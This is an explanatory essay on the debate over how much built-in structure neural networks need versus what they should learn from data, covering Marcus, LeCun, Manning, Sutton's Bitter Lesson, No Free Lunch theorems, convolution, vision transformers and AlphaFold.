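# Can neural networks be made interpretable and robust? The innate-structure debate over deep learning

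## What the dispute is about

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that get most of their behaviour from adjusting numbers to fit examples, rather than from rules a programmer writes. They run chatbots, image recognisers and driver-assistance systems. For decades researchers have argued about how much of such a system its designers should fix in advance and how much it should learn from data. Built-in (or innate) structure is anything supplied by the designers, rather than learned from data, that shapes what a system computes or learns. Nativists in this dispute hold that capable and reliable AI needs substantial built-in structure, and they expect networks without it to fail in unfamiliar situations and be hard to explain. Empiricists hold that general learning methods should acquire nearly all structure from data, and they expect learning at scale to find better structure than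 people can design.

### How a neural network learns

A network consists of many simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results together with one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. One popular function leaves a positive total as it is and turns a negative one into zero. A unit with two inputs then computes

$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)$$

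The units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The first layer receives raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last layer gives the answer. "Deep learning" means training networks with many layers. In *Deep Learning for AI*, their 2018 Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton attribute its success largely to this depth, because each layer can combine the features of the layer below into more abstract ones.

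Training sets the weights and biases by repeated error correction. Suppose the unit above has inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.3. It outputs 0.3. If the right answer was 1, the squared error is 0.49. Calculus shows which way to move each weight and the bias to shrink that error, and how strongly the error depends on each. One small step changes the weights to 0.64 and −0.93 and the bias to 0.37, which raises the output to 0.72. The first weight changes more than the second because its input was larger. In a big network, the same calculation runs backwards from the last layer to the first to find a correction for every weight. Training repeats this over a huge number of examples. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers.

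Low error on the training examples proves little, since a network could have memorised them. Researchers therefore hold some examples back as test data to measure generalisation, which is performance on cases that were not in the training data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes grokking, in which a network apparently only memorises for a long stretch of training and then abruptly starts to get unseen cases right.

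Even a good test score rests on the assumption that the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. Bengio and colleagues call this unrealistic because the world changes, partly through people's actions. They say the best systems at the time tended to do worse outside the laboratory.

### Inside a transformer

The transformer, a network design from 2017, is the standard architecture of large language models, including OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Its basic training task is to predict how a text continues. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives the sizes for GPT-2, an early model of this kind whose smallest version researchers often study. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and first converts each token into a list of 768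 numbers. At this point the list doesn't reflect the surrounding words, so "bank" gets the same numbers in a text about loans as in a text about rivers, apart from some information about its position.

From here on, each token has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Two kinds of layer alternate, and each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in.

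An attention layer moves information between tokens. It contains several attention heads that work side by side, 12 of them per layer in the small GPT-2. From each token's stream a head computes three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores the match between the current token's query and the key of every token up to that point, turns the scores into proportions that sum to 1, and takes the average of the values in those proportions. It then adds this average, expanded to the size of the stream, to the current token's stream. If $z_i$ is the stream of token $i$, $a_{ij}^{h}$ the proportion that head $h$ gives to token $j$, and $v_j^{h}$ the expanded value, the whole layer does this:

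$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{h}\, v_j^{h}$$

In Beckmann and Queloz's example, the token "bank" appears in a text that has already mentioned water, mud and fish. Attention heads can carry that information into the residual stream for "bank", and later layers can then treat the word as meaning a riverbank.

The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron, is an ordinary network like the one in the previous section. It reads only the current token's stream and adds its result to that stream. Since all layers share the stream, a layer can use what earlier layers added, even distant ones. For example, a head in the second layer can read what a head in the first layer wrote. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) singles out this case as important. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token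 in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token.

Designers choose the number of layers and heads, the attention rule and the training task, but training determines what a particular head responds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Nativists and empiricists disagree about whether this is a weakness.

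### Plato, Locke and the machines

Philosophers argued about how much of the human mind is innate long before anyone asked the same question about computers. In Plato's *Meno*, a slave boy with no schooling turns out to know some geometry, which Plato took as evidence that the knowledge was in him already. John Locke compared the mind at birth to white paper that experience fills in. Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children could not pick up language as they do without an inborn "language acquisition device". The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, traces this history and sides with Chomsky, but he also points out that hardly anybody now denies that both innate structure and learning matter. Chomsky's device is itself a device for learning, and Locke denied only that people are born with ideas. As the philosopher Cameron Buckner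 (2023) stresses in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, Locke took it for granted that people are born with memory and with abilities to combine and compare what the senses deliver. For Buckner, the live disagreement is about how specialised the starting equipment has to be. Nativists want parts made for particular domains, such as objects, number or grammar, while empiricists think a small set of general-purpose parts will do.

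### Two public exchanges

On 5 October 2017 Marcus debated Yann LeCun at New York University, where both taught and LeCun also held a post at Facebook's AI research group. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, billed the event as a "nature-nurture" debate in the foundations of AI. LeCun's camp expected general mechanisms for learning from the environment to play the largest part in advanced AI, while Marcus's camp expected systems built on those mechanisms to stay limited unless designers added far more domain-specific machinery. Marcus presented a list of ten things worth building in, including causality. By his account, when the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on the list, LeCun replied that none of the ten needed to be innate. That account fits what LeCun said in public four months later.

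LeCun's own work supported Marcus's side, because the convolutional network that made LeCun's name is a clear example of built-in structure. It applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so if it can detect a pattern in one corner, it can detect that pattern in any other. Marcus also cited a 1989 paper in which LeCun had written that generalisation improves as designers build in more knowledge of the task.

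LeCun in effect gave his answer on 2 February 2018, in a discussion at Stanford with Christopher Manning, who researches language and computing there. LeCun called structure a "necessary evil", while Manning called it a "necessary good". The moderator, See (2018), published a summary of their reasons. LeCun objected that every structural choice carries an assumption that will be wrong for some part of the data. The assumption may also go out of date, and he could imagine his own convolutional networks becoming obsolete within ten years. He regarded such structures mostly as aids that make training work, and claimed that a similar network without them would do just as well after longer training. As an example, he said that the brain has no convolution wired in but still learns to detect edges.

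Manning thought the right structure would let a system learn more from less data, and at a higher level of abstraction. Language is recursive, with phrases inside phrases, so he wanted networks for language to be recursive too, though he admitted that these networks had had mixed success. It bothered him more that plentiful data and computing let researchers in his field get by with what he called "glorified nearest neighbor learning", which amounts to matching a new case to the most similar old ones. He thought this abundance also took away the incentive to build anything that learned efficiently.

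Manning and LeCun both wanted machines that learn from observation, without people labelling every example. Manning expected the right built-in structure to make such learning possible, while LeCun expected that once such learning worked, the built-in structure would be unnecessary.

For text, at least, developments have favoured LeCun's position. Transformers learned language by predicting it, with no recursive grammar in their design. In a conversation with James Manyika, LeCun recalled that he had advocated this kind of training for years but had not expected it to succeed mainly with language (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). Manning's more recent work also bears on his old complaint. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) tracked the small GPT-2 through its training and found that when it learned a grammatical construction, behaviour that held for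 a whole class of words appeared before behaviour specific to single words. This is the opposite of what one would expect from nearest-neighbour matching. However, the study covers only one small model, and its result does not address Manning's point about the sheer quantity of data. Convolutional networks are still used in phone cameras and medical scans, as Dina (2026) reported in July 2026 in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

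That article was about LeCun's departure from Meta to start a firm that builds "world models", which predict how the world will change after a given action. LeCun thinks language models will not lead to real intelligence, but he has not joined the advocates of built-in structure. In his conversation with Manyika, he makes clear that he wants the network to find its own abstract description of the world, leaving out whatever it cannot predict. Marcus, in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, shares the doubts about language models but rejects LeCun's remedy. He wants a world model full of explicit knowledge about time, space, causality and objects that a program can look up and reason with, and he dismisses LeCun's version as "just another opaque, uninterpretable neural network". Someone's opinion of language models is therefore a poor guide to their position on built-in structure.

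### Three questions that often run together

The debate tends to conflate two different criticisms of neural networks, that they are opaque and that they are unreliable. In Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus hopes that finding the innate basis of symbolic thought will bring AI closer to being "safe, trustworthy and interpretable" together. It might, but three separate questions are involved, and an argument that settles one can leave the others open.

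A company trains a spam filter on last year's mail. The filter generalises reliably if it correctly sorts messages that were not in its training data, including ones that combine familiar elements in new ways. It is robust if it stays correct when conditions change, for example because the company opens an office in another country or spammers start writing messages to get past it. It is interpretable to the extent that people can understand how it classifies messages.

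A system can easily be interpretable or robust without being both. A one-line rule that blocks every message containing "free money" is perfectly transparent, but it stops working when spammers misspell the phrase. Human eyesight copes with fog, bad drawings and odd angles, but no one can fully explain how. In deep learning, convolution helps a network recognise a pattern that has moved, but it does not reveal which patterns the network has learned. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers had to develop special visualisation techniques to discover, in 2014, that the early layers of a well-known convolutional network detected edges.

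Interpretability and robustness are also connected. Two networks can give identical answers on a test while one uses a sound method and the other uses a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but is not the one its designers intended. The shortcut is liable to fail under distribution shift, when the network is used on data that differ in kind from its training data.

Anyone who lets an AI system make consequential decisions relies on it to keep behaving as it did in testing. If people cannot tell from test scores whether a network uses a sound method or a shortcut, the first sign of trouble may be a failure in use, unless someone can look inside the network and see which it uses. Barez and colleagues argue for looking inside, but they concede that researchers have mostly assumed, and rarely tested, that understanding a network leads to making it safer.

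## What counts as built-in structure

In their New York debate, Marcus complained that papers at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, ignored innate structure, while LeCun said the opposite. Niven concluded in *Interview with Data Skeptic* that the two had different ideas of what innate structure is. Most neural networks have little of it if only ready-made concepts count, such as object or cause, but it is everywhere if layers, wiring and learning rules count too.

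The broad sense, which covers everything the designers supplied, is the safer starting point. The related term inductive bias means whatever leads a learner to one generalisation rather than others that fit its data equally well. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) traces this notion to a 1980 definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Built-in structure is one source of inductive bias, and earlier training is another, since what a network learns from one body of data affects how it generalises from the next.

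### Marcus's formula and his list

Marcus describes the mind of a person or a machine as a function of four things:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats for representing things, such as trees, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. The formula works as a checklist, though nobody can calculate anything with it. A true blank slate would set *r* and *k* to zero and *a* to almost zero, leaving little more than a rule for adjusting weights in response to rewards. Marcus attributes this view to Locke and thinks LeCun comes close to it.

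For the debate, Marcus drew up ten candidates for building in. They came from his own book *The Algebraic Mind* and from Elizabeth Spelke's research on what infants know:

1. representations of objects
2. structured representations, whose parts combine as in algebra
3. operations over variables, such as a rule that works for any *x*
4. the difference between a type (cups) and a token (this cup)
5. ways to represent sets, places, routes, obstacles and individuals that last over time
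6. affordances, meaning what an object lets someone do with it
7. contiguity in space and time
8. causality
9. translational invariance, or recognising a thing wherever it appears
10. weighing costs against benefits

He later regretted leaving out time, and perhaps the ability to infer other people's intentions.

LeCun replied that none of the ten need to be innate. This allows that building in causality might help, as long as a system could also learn it. Marcus admits that his positive case is the weaker part of his argument, because he knew of no systematic search for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across many tasks. LeCun's own position isn't entirely a blank slate, since he later accepted that a network might not need to learn local connectivity, in which units connect only to nearby ones.

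The linguist Norbert Hornstein shares Marcus's nativism but objects to measuring innateness by amount, and would rather ask what kind of machinery is innate. In *What's innate?* (2018), a post on the blog Faculty of Language, he points out that learning requires a mechanism that the learner can't have learned, so everyone assumes a good deal of innate machinery. He also argues that asking how much favours the empiricists, since a theory with less machinery looks better, other things being equal.

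### Why some bias is unavoidable

Suppose a learner receives three data points: 1 goes with 2, 2 goes with 4, and 3 goes with 6. It has to predict what goes with 4. Doubling gives 8, while adding the last two answers gives 10. Both rules fit the data perfectly, and so does every rule of the form

$$y = 2x + c\,(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

because the added term is zero at all three points. At $x = 4$ the formula gives $8 + 6c$, so a suitable $c$ yields any answer whatsoever. If the learner says 8, something other than the data made it favour doubling.

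The No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, generalise this point. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner knows which of six kinds are tasty and has to guess about the other two. There are four possibilities: both are tasty, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and none right in one case, so every learner has an average error of one half.

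If all possible worlds count equally, no learning algorithm does better on unseen cases than any other. Researchers often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, testing each on held-back data and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, shows that when all worlds count equally, keeping the worst one would work just as well.

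But that equal weighting already rules out learning. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain, it makes the learner's guess about an untasted kind of oatmeal no better than a coin toss, however many kinds it has tried. They drop the assumption and keep the weaker result that any algorithm working from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This proves that every such learner needs some bias, but not which bias or how much. Wolpert doesn't recommend equal weighting either. He holds that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it actually meets.

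Marcus cites the theorem to show that *a* can't literally be zero, and he is right. The theorem doesn't show that each kind of problem needs a specially designed learner, though other people have used it to argue this. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) starts from the length of the shortest program that can produce a given dataset. At most one in 512 strings of bits has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself, so if all datasets were equally likely, almost all of them would be noise. Real datasets compress well, and neural networks favour simple patterns too. Even untrained GPT models with random weights favoured simple number sequences.

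One general preference for simplicity might then serve many domains, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) had already argued in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. Wolpert replies that such arguments assume a particular distribution of problems. They do, but empiricists can accept this. They need only deny that every domain requires its own machinery, and the no-free-lunch theorem gives them no reason to believe that it does.

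### What convolution assumes

A learner that assumes only that similar inputs have similar outputs can need an impractical number of examples. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025), general theory then lets its error fall no faster than about $P^{-1/d}$, where $P$ is the number of examples and $d$ the number of input values. A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 input values, so halving the error would take $2^{1024}$ times as many examples, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Networks do learn from images, so images must have much more regularity than this assumption captures. Designers can build a guess about that regularity into the network.

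Convolution is the best-known built-in assumption. A fully connected layer that turns a 32 by 32 image into another 32 by 32 grid of numbers has a separate weight for each pairing of a pixel with an output, which makes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights, ignoring biases. If each output depends only on the 3 by 3 patch of pixels around its position, with zeros filling in beyond the edge, the layer has 1,024 × 9 = 9,216 weights. A convolutional layer also uses the same nine weights at every position, so it has only 9 in total.

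The first cut assumes locality, meaning that the useful patterns at this stage involve neighbouring pixels. The second assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. Weight sharing makes the layer equivariant, so if the image moves two pixels to the right, the output does too, except near the borders. A fully connected layer would have to learn a separate edge detector for each position from examples with edges there.

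The nine-weight layer is a special case of the million-weight layer, with most weights at zero and the rest tied together, so it can't compute anything new. The designers have excluded the larger layer's other computations, including some they might want. For example, a single 3 by 3 filter can't flip an image from left to right. Convolution also assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Marcus mentions that this is only roughly true in the board game Go, where many patterns of stones mean much the same anywhere on the board except near the edge. With enough data, a network may not need the reduction in weights, as empiricists expect.

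### Where structure can enter

Architecture is only one place for an assumption. Suppose designers want an image classifier to give the same answer wherever a cat is in the picture. They have at least four options:

| Where the structure enters | What the designers do |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Use the same filter weights at every position, then pool the results |
| Training objective | Penalise the network when its answers to a picture and a shifted copy differ |
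| Training data | Add shifted copies of each picture with the same label |
| External part | Have a separate program find the animal and centre it before the network receives the picture |

The training objective is the quantity a network is trained to improve, such as the accuracy of next-word prediction. Even people who dislike built-in structure have to choose an objective. See (2018), in *deep learning structure and innate priors*, reports that LeCun and Manning agreed at Stanford that a machine's reward should be innate, so that understanding the world correctly would be its own reward. LeCun proposed learning by constantly predicting "everything from everything".

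Data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples, is an awkward case for the definition. The network learns from the copies that a shifted cat is still a cat, but the designers already knew this and made the copies to teach it. Their choice of transformation counts as built-in structure, and the resulting weights count as learned. An unedited collection of photographs counts as experience, although somebody had to choose it, so there is no sharp line between built-in structure and experience. Marcus also counts as built-in structure a curriculum, in which the designers arrange the order of the training examples, as well as the number of layers, the meaning of the inputs and outputs, and the learning rate. He complains that researchers rarely discuss such choices as questions about innateness.

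### Hard constraints and soft preferences

Sharing weights across positions is a hard constraint because training cannot make them differ, whereas adding shifted copies of training examples creates a soft preference that other evidence can outweigh.

The number puzzle shows the difference. One learner can only use $c = 0$, so it always answers 8 for $x = 4$. Another can use any $c$ but adds a penalty of $c^2$ to its squared error. On the original three points it also chooses $c = 0$, because any other value adds a penalty without reducing the error. Suppose a fourth example pairs $x = 4$ with 14. If the $2x$ part of the rule stays fixed, the second learner moves to $c \approx 0.97$ and predicts about 13.8, while the first still predicts 8.

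Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks soft preferences explain why very large networks generalise at all. They can represent an enormous range of rules, but they favour simple ones that fit. Goldblum and colleagues use a bound that makes the idea precise. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln (1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the error rate on $n$ training examples, $R$ is the expected error rate on new cases from the same source, and $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the learned rule. The number of weights doesn't appear. With 100,000 examples and $\delta$ at 1%, a rule that fits into 1,000 bits has an error rate at most 6 percentage points above its training error. For a rule that needs 100,000 bits the margin is 59 points, which is useless. The bound offers no protection when the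 new cases come from a different source.

Linguists in Chomsky's tradition have mostly pictured innate structure as hard limits on the grammars a child can consider. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that language models don't refute innate biases but show that such biases can look very different from what these linguists expected. It maintains that soft constraints matter more in large networks than the outer limits of what the network could represent. It cites a 2024 experiment in which models that had not been programmed with a grammar learned English more easily than any of the "impossible" variants tested.

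Soft preferences also weaken LeCun's objection that every structural assumption is wrong for some of the data, because training can override a soft preference where the preference is wrong. But designers can then no longer guarantee that the network will follow the assumption. A network that learned to handle shifts from shifted copies of its training examples may still fail on a shift larger than any in its training data.

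### General-purpose or made for one domain

Buckner (2023) argues in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* that Marcus's formula allows empiricists absurdly little innate structure. Even the behaviourists, who tried to explain behaviour through simple conditioning, assumed more than Marcus's blank slate, because they needed innate drives, senses and reflexes for conditioning to start.

Buckner judges how specialised an innate resource is by the range of inputs to which it responds. A module that flicks out the tongue only for flies is highly domain-specific, while a memory that can store any experience is domain-general. His moderate empiricism excludes innate concepts but allows general-purpose faculties such as memory, attention and imagination. On this view, concepts first arise when general operations transform sensory input. For AI, he recommends networks with a separate module for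 each faculty, and calls this programme the "DoGMA", for domain-general modular architecture. He intends the name to warn empiricists that they should give up the programme if the evidence turns against it.

Convolution passes Buckner's test. It assumes much less than an innate geometry would, and it can help with any data with the right kind of regularity, not only pictures. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as ad clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to convolutional networks designed for vision. The networks generalised, although neighbouring "pixels" had no spatial relation. This result supports Buckner's broader hope that one architecture can serve many domains, but it doesn't show that shift-invariance is useful for non-spatial data. The researchers attribute the networks' success to a general preference for simplicity.

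Breadth alone can't separate the two camps. Operations over variables are on the nativist's list, yet they are very domain-general, since they apply to arithmetic, grammar and planning alike. Buckner concedes that the camps are now so close that one judge could call a position "slightly nativist" and another could call it "mostly empiricist", so he also looks at the format of the structure. Nativists prefer to write it in explicit symbols with a readable meaning, while empiricists prefer to put it into the wiring of the network. Someone who wants interpretable AI may care more about format than about breadth.

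### AlphaZero, attention and evolution

In 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. The paper, "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge", described the program as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Its successor AlphaZero also played chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

Marcus listed what the designers had supplied. They gave the programs the rules and the layout of the board, used convolutional layers, and added Monte Carlo tree search, which explores moves and countermoves and keeps statistics on how well they turn out. For Go, they also exploited the board's symmetry by using reflected and rotated positions, but they left this out for chess, where it would have done harm. The designers thus built in structure through the architecture, the data and external parts, and they also set the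 objective of winning.

The blank-slate description is true of strategy. AlphaGo Zero studied no human games, yet it beat earlier versions that had learned from human games with the help of handcrafted features. DeepMind had removed human expertise about playing well but kept much other built-in structure. Marcus contrasts this with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had no tree search and received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. He assumes the Atari system would have failed at top-level Go, and infers that AlphaZero owed part of its strength to the extra structure. This is plausible, but he had no published test to cite. DeepMind's MuZero later matched AlphaZero without knowing the rules in advance, though it kept the tree search.

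Buckner is more suspicious of convolutional layers with settings chosen for Go than of tree search, which he accepts as long as it works equally well in many other domains. That condition is hard to meet because, as Marcus points out, tree search was of little use for the Atari games, where short-term tactics were mostly enough. Tree search is much more general than a fly detector but much less so than a memory.

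Attention also makes it hard to say what counts as built-in structure. In a convolutional layer, designers decide which inputs each output depends on, but a transformer computes these dependencies afresh for every text. If the token "bank" draws on "water" and "mud" in one text, no designer specified that connection, and it lasts only for that text. See concluded from the Stanford discussion that there is "no easy distinction" between structure that designers hard-wire and structure that a machine computes as it goes. LeCun and Manning disagreed about which kind of structure the hierarchy in a convolutional network was.

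The attention rule is built in, while the weights that produce the queries and keys are learned. The network computes the attention proportions for a particular text as it runs, so they are neither built in nor learned. The rule also builds in the assumption that word order doesn't matter, because if attention can reach every token and has no information about position, shuffling the tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way. GPT-2's designers corrected for this with more built-in structure. They added position information and let each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

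Some critics of nativism reply that innate knowledge is learned too, because evolution is just learning on a longer time scale. Marcus considers this one of the weakest replies he has heard. He argues that if "learning" includes evolution, it includes everything Plato, Locke and Chomsky proposed, and one might as well say that rock formations learn. He sees evolution as a way of building machines that have prior knowledge. This fits the definition of built-in structure as what a particular learner has before its own experience begins.

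The reply is stronger for machines, because designers also choose structure by looking at data. They try many designs and keep the one that best predicts held-back examples. Goldblum and colleagues argue that an algorithm can make this choice automatically, and found that it overfits little even with many candidates. The chosen design is then built into the network, but the larger procedure learned it from data. People still had to supply the candidates and the rule for choosing between them. That rule is cross-validation, and Wolpert's theorem applies to it as well: it beats choosing the candidate that predicts held-back examples worst only if the world meets some condition that, he says, no one has managed to formalise.

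## The case for leaving structure to learning

The best-known argument for leaving structure to learning is Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. He argues that over seventy years of AI research, methods that use more and more computation have beaten methods that use what people know about a problem.

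### The bitter lesson

The argument has four premises:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to exploit growing amounts of computation.

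Sutton concludes that designers should build in only general methods for discovering structure. He would leave out space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, some of which Marcus wants to build in. Sutton's argument rests on the falling price of computation. If computing power were constant, adding human knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a program, but far more computing power becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project.

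His first example is chess, where most researchers had relied on human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 used massive, deep search. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with learning from self-play added. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

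Nobody disputes that researchers build in what they know. Sutton's claim that this "always helps" in the short term is too strong, since Manning admitted that recursive networks for language had mixed results from the start. But Sutton's conclusion depends only on his claims about the long run, and his only evidence for those is historical. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general-purpose models, makes this criticism of him and a similar one of his opponents, arguing that most of the debate has consisted of assertion and isolated demonstrations. Sutton chose cases in which general methods won, so he can't use them to show how often such methods win. The cases also don't prove that built-in knowledge was what held the losing methods back.

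He does suggest how it could. Human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it worse at using extra computation, and researchers who spend time building in knowledge have less time to work on methods that use computation. But he concedes that the two "need not run counter to each other", and they didn't in his fourth example, computer vision. Modern networks, he writes, have discarded the edges and hand-designed features of earlier programs and use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution is itself an assumption about symmetry, so these networks still have some built-in structure, though much less than the programs they outperformed.

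Search is hard to classify for a similar reason. Although Sutton and Marcus agree about what AlphaZero contains, Sutton treats search as a general method, while Marcus counts the program's tree search among the things its designers built in.

The lesson is more plausible as a warning against structure that stops a method from improving with more computation. Researchers can test whether a given piece of structure does that by training networks with and without it at larger and larger scales.

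### When a wrong assumption still helps

LeCun's argument, unlike Sutton's, doesn't rely on historical evidence. If every structural assumption is wrong for some of the data, a network that can't abandon an assumption will keep making the resulting errors however much it learns. Whether this justifies dropping the assumption depends on how wrong it is and how much data there is.

Suppose a program has to estimate an unknown number from $n$ noisy measurements, and the noise in each has a variance of 1. If the program averages the measurements, its expected squared error is $1/n$. If the designers instead fix the answer in advance and their guess is off by $b = 0.1$, the squared error is $b^2 = 0.01$, whatever the measurements are. Learning from the measurements therefore has a higher expected error than the wrong guess when $n$ is below 100, and a lower one when $n$ is above 100.

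The program could also mix the two. If it gives the measured average a weight of $w$ and the guess a weight of $1 - w$, its expected squared error is

$$\frac{w^2}{n} + (1-w)^2\, b^2$$

The first term comes from the noise and the second from the wrong guess. The best weight is $w = n/(n + 1/b^2)$, which here is $n/(n+100)$, and it reduces the error to $1/(n+100)$.

| Measurements | Fixed guess | Data alone | Best mix |
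|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 |

The mix is a soft preference, and with the right weight it is never worse than either alternative. Although the guess is wrong, it helps as much as a hundred extra measurements would, whatever the value of $n$. LeCun's premise therefore supports softening an assumption, but he wanted it to support more. With 10,000 measurements, though, the mix is only about 1% better than the data alone, so someone with plenty of data might reasonably leave out the guess.

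The best weight also depends on $b$, which the designers don't know. If they think their guess is off by only 0.01, they will treat it as worth 10,000 measurements. Given 10,000 real measurements, they will then weight the two equally and get an error of about 0.0025, 25 times what they would get by ignoring the guess. They can avoid this by tuning the weight on held-back data, but then the program is learning how much to rely on the guess, which an empiricist would accept.

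Some assumptions are exactly true. In that case $b = 0$, and the best mix gives the data no weight, which makes the assumption a hard constraint. In physics, for example, rotating an isolated molecule doesn't change its energy. Convolution's assumption about photographs is only roughly true, so LeCun's argument should be stronger for photographs than for molecules.

### Photographs

In the best-known test on photographs, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each picture into square patches and gave them to a standard transformer as if they were words. They trained these vision transformers and convolutional networks on collections of 1.3 million, 14 million and 303 million labelled images, then compared them on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. The convolutional networks did better after training on the smallest collection, but the transformers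 did better after training on the largest.

They also trained on random subsets of the largest collection. One transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar computational cost when both had 9 million images, but did better with 90 million or more. This matches the table above, where a model with a slightly wrong assumption does better until there is enough data. On the full collection, the transformers needed between a quarter and a half of the computation that the convolutional networks needed to reach the same accuracy. Putting a convolutional network in front of the transformer slightly improved small models but not large ones. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

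At the start of training, the transformer had no information about which patches were neighbours. By the end, it had learned similar position codes for nearby patches and for patches in the same row or column. Some attention heads in the lowest layers attended only to nearby patches, much as a convolutional layer does, while others attended across most of the picture, which an early convolutional layer can't do. LeCun had said in 2018 that a network without convolution would do just as well after longer training, and this one had learned a good part of what convolution supplies. Its designers had still built in some structure by choosing the patches and applying the same weights to each one.

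Later work makes the result look less like a defeat for convolution. The 2020 comparison used an older convolutional design. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) updated that design and matched or beat Swin transformers of similar size, even after training on a large dataset. Swin is a vision transformer that limits attention to local windows, so it has some locality built in. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on JFT-4B, a huge labelled dataset, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's AI chips. Their networks matched the published accuracy of vision transformers trained with comparable amounts of computation, and the best reached 90.4% on ImageNet. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention and matched a leading vision transformer with less than a quarter of the computation.

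In 2018, LeCun suggested that convolutional networks might be obsolete within ten years. So far they have become optional but not obsolete. Networks can learn to see without convolution, as empiricists expected, but convolution has not held networks back at the largest scales tested, as Sutton's third premise suggests it should have. Much of what looked in 2020 like a contest between built-in structure and learning was a comparison of older and newer network designs.

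### Proteins, collisions and molecules

Empiricists' favorite example is AlphaFold, because its designers removed built-in structure from a system already known to work. AlphaFold 2, from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. It describes each amino acid, the building block of proteins, by a local frame of reference and a set of angles, and its network is designed to treat rotations of the whole protein consistently. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, presented a successor without this machinery. According to *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction*, the new structure-predicting part works directly on the coordinates of atoms. It learns in training to remove random noise added to the atoms' positions, and it makes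 a prediction by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

The reason for the change fits LeCun's argument well. The assumption that molecules can be described in terms of amino acids was right for proteins, but it is wrong for the DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, such as drugs, that AlphaFold 3 also has to handle.

*How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, a review of AI methods in structural biology, says that this part of AlphaFold 3 abandons almost everything people had credited for AlphaFold 2's success. The review calls the changes to the rest of the system moderate. For example, AlphaFold 3 still compares a protein's sequence with related sequences, though it relies on them less. The designers also changed the prediction method when they dropped the equivariant machinery, so the improvement can't show what dropping it contributed.

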